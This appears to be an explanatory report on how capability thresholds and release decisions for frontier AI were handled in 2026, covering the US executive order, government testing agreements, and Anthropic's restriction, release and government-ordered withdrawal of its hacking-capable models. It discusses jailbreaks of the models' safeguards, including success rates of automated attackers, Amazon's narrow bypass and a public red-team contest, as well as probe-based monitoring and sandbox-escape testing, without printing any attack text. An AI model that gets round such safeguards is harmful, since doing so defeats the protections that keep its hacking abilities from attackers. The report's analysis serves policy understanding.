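# Consistency and predictability of capability thresholds when AI models are released case by case

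## Capability thresholds, release decisions and the 2026 US review order

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model must get extra safeguards, restricted access or no release at all. The abilities are mostly help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. Companies that build the most advanced models write such thresholds into their own policies, and the US government has had plans for one since June 2026. During 2026, the developer or the government decided the release of several leading models one at a time, often without a published standard. Deciding case by case is attractive when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but it leaves open whether similar models from different companies will be treated alike and whether a company can predict how its own model will be treated.

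### From a test result to a release

Before releasing a model, a developer may run dangerous-capability evaluations, sometimes with outside testers, to measure how far the model can help with serious harm. For hacking, testers might give the model computer systems with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. For biology, they might ask it expert questions about laboratory work or run an uplift study, which compares a group attempting a task with the model's help to a group attempting it without. The difference in their performance is the uplift. Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and careless elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

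The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy that sets the thresholds and the steps to take when a model crosses one. If the model crosses none, the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards (refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account). If it crosses one, the developer may strengthen the safeguards and test whether they work, limit access to trusted partners (organizations that may use a model before general release), or withhold the model. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, reporting the test results and safety decisions. A government can get involved at any point in this process by testing the model, setting a threshold, or refusing to allow the release.

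### Consistency and predictability

A system of release decisions is consistent if models with similar capabilities and safeguards get the same decision, regardless of who developed them or when they are reviewed. It is predictable if a developer that knows its own test results can foresee the decision and its timing. A system can have either property without the other, although a good published rule would provide both.

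Two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, have each built a model that solves 65 of the 100 tasks in the same hacking test, and their safeguards are identical. In one country, a single official decides all releases and restricts every model that solves 60 tasks or more, but keeps that threshold secret. Both models are restricted, which is perfectly consistent, but neither company could have predicted it. A second country has no such official, and each company publishes its own threshold and follows it. Aster restricts models that solve 50 tasks and Birch restricts those that solve 80, so Aster's model stays restricted and Birch's goes on sale. These outcomes were fully predictable to anyone who had read both policies and seen the scores, but they were inconsistent because the models had the same score and safeguards.

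The example is simplified, because real models do not have matching scores. One model may be better at finding software flaws and another at exploiting them, or a model may refuse too few requests but come with strict account checks. Anyone who calls two release decisions inconsistent first has to show that the models were comparable, and outsiders often lack the data to do that.

Like models can part ways at the measurement, at the threshold, or at the judgment that turns both into a decision.

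A test score out of 100 is less precise than it looks. A model with a 60 percent chance of solving any given task will average 60 over 100 independent tasks, with a standard deviation of about 5. One run could easily give 55 and the next 65, so if the threshold is 60, chance determines whether the model reaches it. This random variation between runs or sets of tasks is called measurement noise. Elicitation, meaning how testers draw out a model's abilities, can matter more than noise. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of five, it will solve that task at least once in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time. A developer that allows one attempt and another that allows ten will honestly report very different numbers for the same model. Testers must also choose whether to examine the model as the public will get it, refusals included, or with the safeguards off, since a refusal reveals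 little about what the model could have done.

There is also no finished official method for evaluating uplift. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to these evaluations.

Even if everyone measured perfectly and in the same way, Aster and Birch would still reach different conclusions because they set different thresholds. Those thresholds may differ in wording rather than in a number. One company may ask whether its model would help a novice make a weapon, another whether it would help a trained biologist do so, and a third may have no threshold for biology.

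After a model scores above the capability threshold, someone must still decide whether the new safeguards are good enough, whether five or five hundred partners should get the model first, and how long everyone else should wait. Two conscientious officials with the same score and threshold could disagree on all of these questions. The same official could also decide differently in March and in September if a bad incident happened in between.

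The cause matters because fixing one of these problems does little for the others. A common test protocol would not change Aster's 50 or Birch's 80, and a common threshold is of little use if each company decides for itself how hard to test.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over how much of a decision to fix beforehand. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because its content is set before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable after someone has driven. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzed the choice between the two in economic terms. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the content in advance. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people who must guess what the law requires and for the adjudicator who must apply it. When people can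 cheaply find out how a rule applies to something they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose meaning is settled only later.

Kaplow was writing about law in general, but his analysis applies fairly well to AI models. "Restrict any model that solves 60 of these 100 tasks, given ten attempts and the following tools" is a rule. "Restrict any model that would be of serious help to an unskilled attacker" is a standard, which takes much less work to write. Whoever writes the 60-task rule has to find out which tasks actually predict harm, and do so again when models become too capable for the test. That work has to be done for the first decision and makes later ones easier, so it is worthwhile if there will be many similar releases before the test is outdated. The number of such releases is hard to predict because models change so quickly.

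Rules also misclassify some models. The 60-task rule would be overinclusive because it would catch a model that solves 61 easy tasks and threatens no one. It would also be underinclusive because it would pass a model that solves only 20 tasks, including the few that matter to a real attacker. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can be a single score or fifty pages of conditions about tools, safeguards and customers, as long as someone settled the content beforehand. The objection that a single score is too crude therefore supports a more detailed rule, but doesn't by itself justify leaving the matter to an official's discretion.

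A rule has this effect on behavior only if people can find out what it is. The official with the secret 60 is applying a rule in Kaplow's sense, since its content exists in advance. Aster and Birch get equal treatment under it, but it gives them no guidance, so for planning purposes they might as well be facing a standard.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government set out to build something close to that arrangement on June 2, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and does not have the reach of an act of Congress. Much of this one concerns defending government computer networks, but Section 3 covers the release of AI models. It assigned that work to the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency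 (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments had 60 days, until August 1, to complete it.

Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

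The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other War Department officials. In the order, "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or ruling that a particular model has crossed it. Tech Policy Press, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the final decision on a given model. That seems the more natural reading, though the director may well end up doing both. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that this official heads an intelligence agency, where one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST.

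There is a real reason for secrecy, as Tech Policy Press acknowledges: a published hacking benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But secrecy also makes the thresholds less predictable. Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company that takes part will presumably learn how its own model scored, while the public will not, and company engineers without a security clearance may not either. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that the order leaves open which factors will decide coverage and how much of this the government will make public.

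The other task was to design a voluntary framework together with the developers. (The White House finalized it in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.) Under the order the framework should let a developer do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model;
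- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

The option of asking early is the closest the order comes to remedying the secrecy of the threshold. As with an advance ruling from a tax authority, the developer learns whether one model meets the threshold but not where the threshold is. After several such answers, the developer might be able to estimate it roughly, provided it doesn't change.

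In the text of the order, the 30-day period runs up to a model's release to trusted partners, and general release comes at some later date. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) instead described the period as a month of access before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order does not say how long a model may stay with partners alone, so a developer could know the exact day the government's access period will end without knowing when it can sell the model.

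Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Formally, the label prohibits nothing, and a developer may decline to take part. The legal site Just Security argues that the disclaimer concedes little, because the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme anyway. In its analysis, the order invokes no statute that would permit such a scheme, and the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. The order also has no procedure for asking someone other than the original decision-maker to review a decision, so it gives a company that thinks the NSA has mislabeled its model no formal way to contest the label.

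The order would treat participating developers fairly consistently, since a single benchmark and a single official would cover them all, but it would not cover developers that stay out. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also asked Congress to consider the voluntary policy alongside a much more forceful step, the government's demand in June that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. If the government can also do that, a developer cannot rely on the order alone to predict what will happen to its model.

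The government also wants to use these models. Section 2 instructs Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Three days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The label therefore marks a model as both dangerous and useful for defense, so the same score is a reason to restrict some people's access and speed up access for others.

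### CAISI and its testing agreements

The order does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that was already testing AI models. CAISI is a unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and is the industry's main point of contact for testing. It has no power to license or forbid a model, and developers give it access voluntarily.

By June 2, 2026, at least five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were announced in August 2024 and have since been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased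 leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

Having one tester for five companies should make measurement more consistent, because CAISI can apply the same tasks and the same elicitation effort to all of them, which no company can do for its rivals. But the announcement gives no score at which CAISI would object to a release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The division of labor is also odd, because CAISI's stated job is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus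 on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while the order's benchmark is classified and covers only hacking. Commerce, through the director of NIST, is consulted on the work under Section 3 as a whole, but it is not listed among those the NSA director consults on the determination itself.

CAISI has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The federal government has begun using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center's place in the government may be changing too. In October, Reuters cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House,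 where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

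## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer restricts its own model

Two months before Executive Order 14409, Anthropic made a release decision of this kind on its own. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not offer the model for general use. Instead, a program called Project Glasswing would give a limited group of organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

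### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview could often also write exploits, the code an attacker needs to use a flaw to make a machine do something its owner forbids.

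Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports more controlled results. Anthropic used 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts at each, so the test could no longer measure how good it was. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a short description of each. Mythos Preview reproduced 83 percent of them with one try at each, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

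The gap was much wider when the task was to write exploits. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an outdated version of the Firefox browser and asked it to build an exploit that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71 percent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, before Anthropic turned the task into a formal test. Anthropic had left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after such an exploit, and almost every success used the same two bugs. The result therefore does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into most people's browsers.

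Outside testers tried an early version on simulated computer networks. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones because they lacked much of the usual defensive software, but Anthropic also expected a larger computing budget would have raised the scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

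### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic adopted the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February. It stated in a footnote to the April system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the policy's requirements. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed whether the model could help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, act against its developers' intentions, or greatly speed up research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release. Anthropic covered hacking in a separate chapter of the system card.

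Anthropic does have capability thresholds for hacking in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with known attack methods but can't carry out a large operation without people. A Tier 2 model can run complete operations alone and develop new attack methods. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, in Tier 1. Mythos Preview presumably belonged there too, so this framework probably didn't require Anthropic to restrict it either.

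The clearest account of why Anthropic limited the rollout comes from its own security researchers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to write exploits as one of the primary reasons. The researchers were most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join them into a complete attack. The paper describes this danger, but the system card contains no score above which Anthropic would withhold a model because of it.

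It is hard to fault Anthropic for restricting the model anyway. No policy lists every danger in advance, and it would be strange for a developer to release a model it expects to set off a wave of cyberattacks because its policy doesn't cover them. But someone who had read the policy and seen all the scores would have predicted a general release, so customers could not have foreseen the restriction. A rival with a similar model also could not tell whether Anthropic would have restricted that model too.

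Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model. The announcement gave no date and no measure of when the safeguards would be good enough.

### Who got access

Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others also got access, which Anthropic described only as organizations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing program, but the announcement contained no checklist that a hospital supplier or a regional bank could use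 to see whether it qualified.

Under the terms, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with probes, small classifiers that run on the model's internal activity, to detect misuse such as the development of computer worms. It did not block the requests that the probes flagged, because a defender testing a system and an attacker can make the same request. Anthropic therefore had to rely mostly on careful selection of partners to prevent the misuse that refusals prevent in a public model.

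On June 2, the day of the executive order, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each new organization would have to meet Anthropic's requirements.

### How large was the jump?

Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that spring, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering writing exploits and finding flaws separately.

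For exploits, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would not have reached its score until around November. The 90 percent interval is 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is quite uncertain, though Epoch AI considers it clear that there was one. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

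The skeptics had some basis for their reading of the scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, so a large difference in ability could hardly show. Newer, harder tests revealed it. An official who had only the early version and the older tests could reasonably have decided to treat the two models the same way.

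The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because scores on every public benchmark for it were already near the maximum. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws on record for 21 notable organizations and found that the count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The new model may not explain all of the increase, because Project Glasswing also paid for much additional searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it unprompted.

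Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but curl is an unusually hard case because other AI scanners had already checked the code. Epoch AI guesses that the model's practical advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which could save people a lot of checking.

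Anthropic's researchers were most worried about exploits, where the public evidence of a jump is strongest, so the doubt about finding flaws matters less to the company's decision.

### OpenAI's program for vetted defenders

A week after Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). GPT-5.4 was already available to the public, although OpenAI had rated it "high" for hacking ability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI believed its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release and expected versions of them to be sufficient for the stronger models it was about to launch.

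The new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a variant of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work and to do some extra tasks, such as analyzing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI offered it through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February. Users who verified their identity got existing models with fewer refusals. Those who also showed that they were cybersecurity defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber.

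OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The program-wide figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing the model's initial release with Project Glasswing. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and AISI for testing.

The two companies explained their choices of users differently. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time, and did not think it appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI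 briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). If OpenAI kept to this approach, two similar security firms should have had similar chances of getting access. It is less clear that this was true of Glasswing's first round, whose participants were hand-picked.

In October, Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and began moving Glasswing members into one of them.

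### Did the two companies treat similar models alike?

At first sight, the two companies acted differently, since Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI sold GPT-5.4 and then GPT-5.5 to everyone. The contrast is stranger because OpenAI had classified its model as crossing a hacking threshold but still put it on general sale, with safeguards, while Anthropic restricted its model even though its own policy did not require it to.

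The result depends heavily on which models one compares. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a poor match for Mythos Preview because it was a more permissive version of a model the public already had, and OpenAI announced it without any hacking scores. GPT-5.5 is a better match. Anthropic tested it alongside its own models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards points for each step towards full control. Mythos Preview earned 69 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 34 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, earned 40 percent.

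On that test, the two companies' released models performed about equally, and the model Anthropic held back did far better than either. This is consistent with the companies treating similar models alike. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single benchmark run by one of the two competitors, and the companies' own tests differ in ways that make their published scores hard to compare.

OpenAI might well have released a model as strong as Mythos Preview. It said in April that it expected its current kind of safeguards to be enough for more powerful models, whereas Anthropic thought its own safeguards were not yet good enough for a model of this class. If OpenAI would have released such a model, the two companies disagreed about how much protection a given level of ability requires, but this wasn't apparent in April because OpenAI had no publicly known model at that level.

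### What had changed by June

On June 9, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. A government order soon interrupted the release.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and that model was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, which at first went only to Glasswing partners, did at least as well as Mythos Preview in all of Anthropic's reported hacking tests. It wrote a working Firefox exploit in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 71 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI found the two about equal overall, though only Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

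The difference was the safeguards. In Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic applied this to cybersecurity, to most requests about biology and chemistry, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters too broad to launch sooner, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

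Anthropic had followed its April plan of trying safeguards on Opus models first, and the later safeguards were much harder to get around. An automated attacker that tried to trick the models into simple hacking tasks succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. A public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. However, the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and could not automate their attacks as a real adversary would.

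Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to patch them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. It had not announced that standard in April, so customers could expect a public model of this class but did not know what would count as ready. AISI's results suggest that the model's readiness was a close judgment. Within hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about attacks, and after about two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They had not obtained a complete long attack when the model went on sale, and were still trying.

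## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn by government order and restored

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), no earlier US action had restricted access to advanced AI so severely. Mythos 5 became available again to selected US organizations on June 26, and Fable 5 to the public on July 1.

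### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the company had tested the model with the government and received its approval. It remains unclear whether officials gave approval or only did not object, and approval would be a much stronger signal.

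Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls when it learned of this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off access without any such threat. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

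On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already notified the company. Jassy had mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. DigitalToday reported that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient.

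Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. On either account, Anthropic received a binding order less than a working day after first hearing the government's demand.

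Lutnick required a license for any export of the two models and for any transfer to a "foreign person" anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking all users from both models. Its other models stayed available.

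### The legal power and the reasons given

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security noted that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

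Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get hold of an item. The law firm granted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave concern about this risk a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the risk to justify a license requirement that covered every foreign person.

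Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

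Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best available reply, that a foreign company could ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because someone can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form, with difficulty, and the regulations still don't treat showing the compiled form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal framework plausible on its face and thought that controls on the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) would fit the law best. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

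Lutnick wrote that the reason was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. He did not say which military uses he meant, and according to Anthropic he gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic heard about the jailbreak in conversation, and said that night that it had received only verbal evidence. The written and spoken reasons are compatible, since a jailbroken Fable 5 could be useful to a Chinese spy. But a rival developer who read the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, would be unlikely to guess that a jailbreak had prompted it.

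### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, publicly made the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and when Anthropic refused, it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

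Even someone who doubts the cyber weapon claim could reasonably support pausing sales while engineers investigate a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards are all that keeps the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and when someone finds a gap, nobody knows immediately how far it extends. Pausing is cautious, especially with hundreds of millions of users.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, and had warned of this at launch. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have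 to stop releasing new ones.

Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Amazon's researchers had in one case also got the model to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

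Anthropic explained this by saying that it deliberately made its filters broad, so that they also block probably harmless requests as a safety margin. According to Anthropic, a user who gets slightly past the filters reaches only those requests and none of the dangerous abilities. That would answer the government's argument if Anthropic is right about where the jailbreak stopped.

Most of the evidence for Anthropic's view comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, but it did get some outside support. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They considered the Mythos models good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according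 to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

This makes it rather hard to see the shutdown as the result of a test that Fable 5 failed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes assessments. Perhaps CAISI or the NSA was worried about what the model could do if someone completely bypassed its safeguards, a separate question from how strong those safeguards were. Kessler's answers, as reported by S&P Global (2026), do not establish whether this was the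 concern.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

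On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and agencies named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. In passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the discussions had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He did not say what change had satisfied him, and he reserved the right to alter the list of organizations "at any time". Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) notes that the government also did not disclose the list.

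Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Anthropic's filters. The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for why the original order included Mythos 5. Bypassing Fable 5's filters did little to make Mythos 5 more dangerous, since its users already worked without some of them. The earlier dispute over the Korean company seems a likelier reason, though officials have not given it as one.

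Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 still went only to a set of US organizations while Anthropic negotiated with the government about the other Glasswing partners, even though the company formally no longer needed a license to give them access.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick listed three commitments in the June 30 letter, which The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes. Anthropic would:

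- proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models;
- work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

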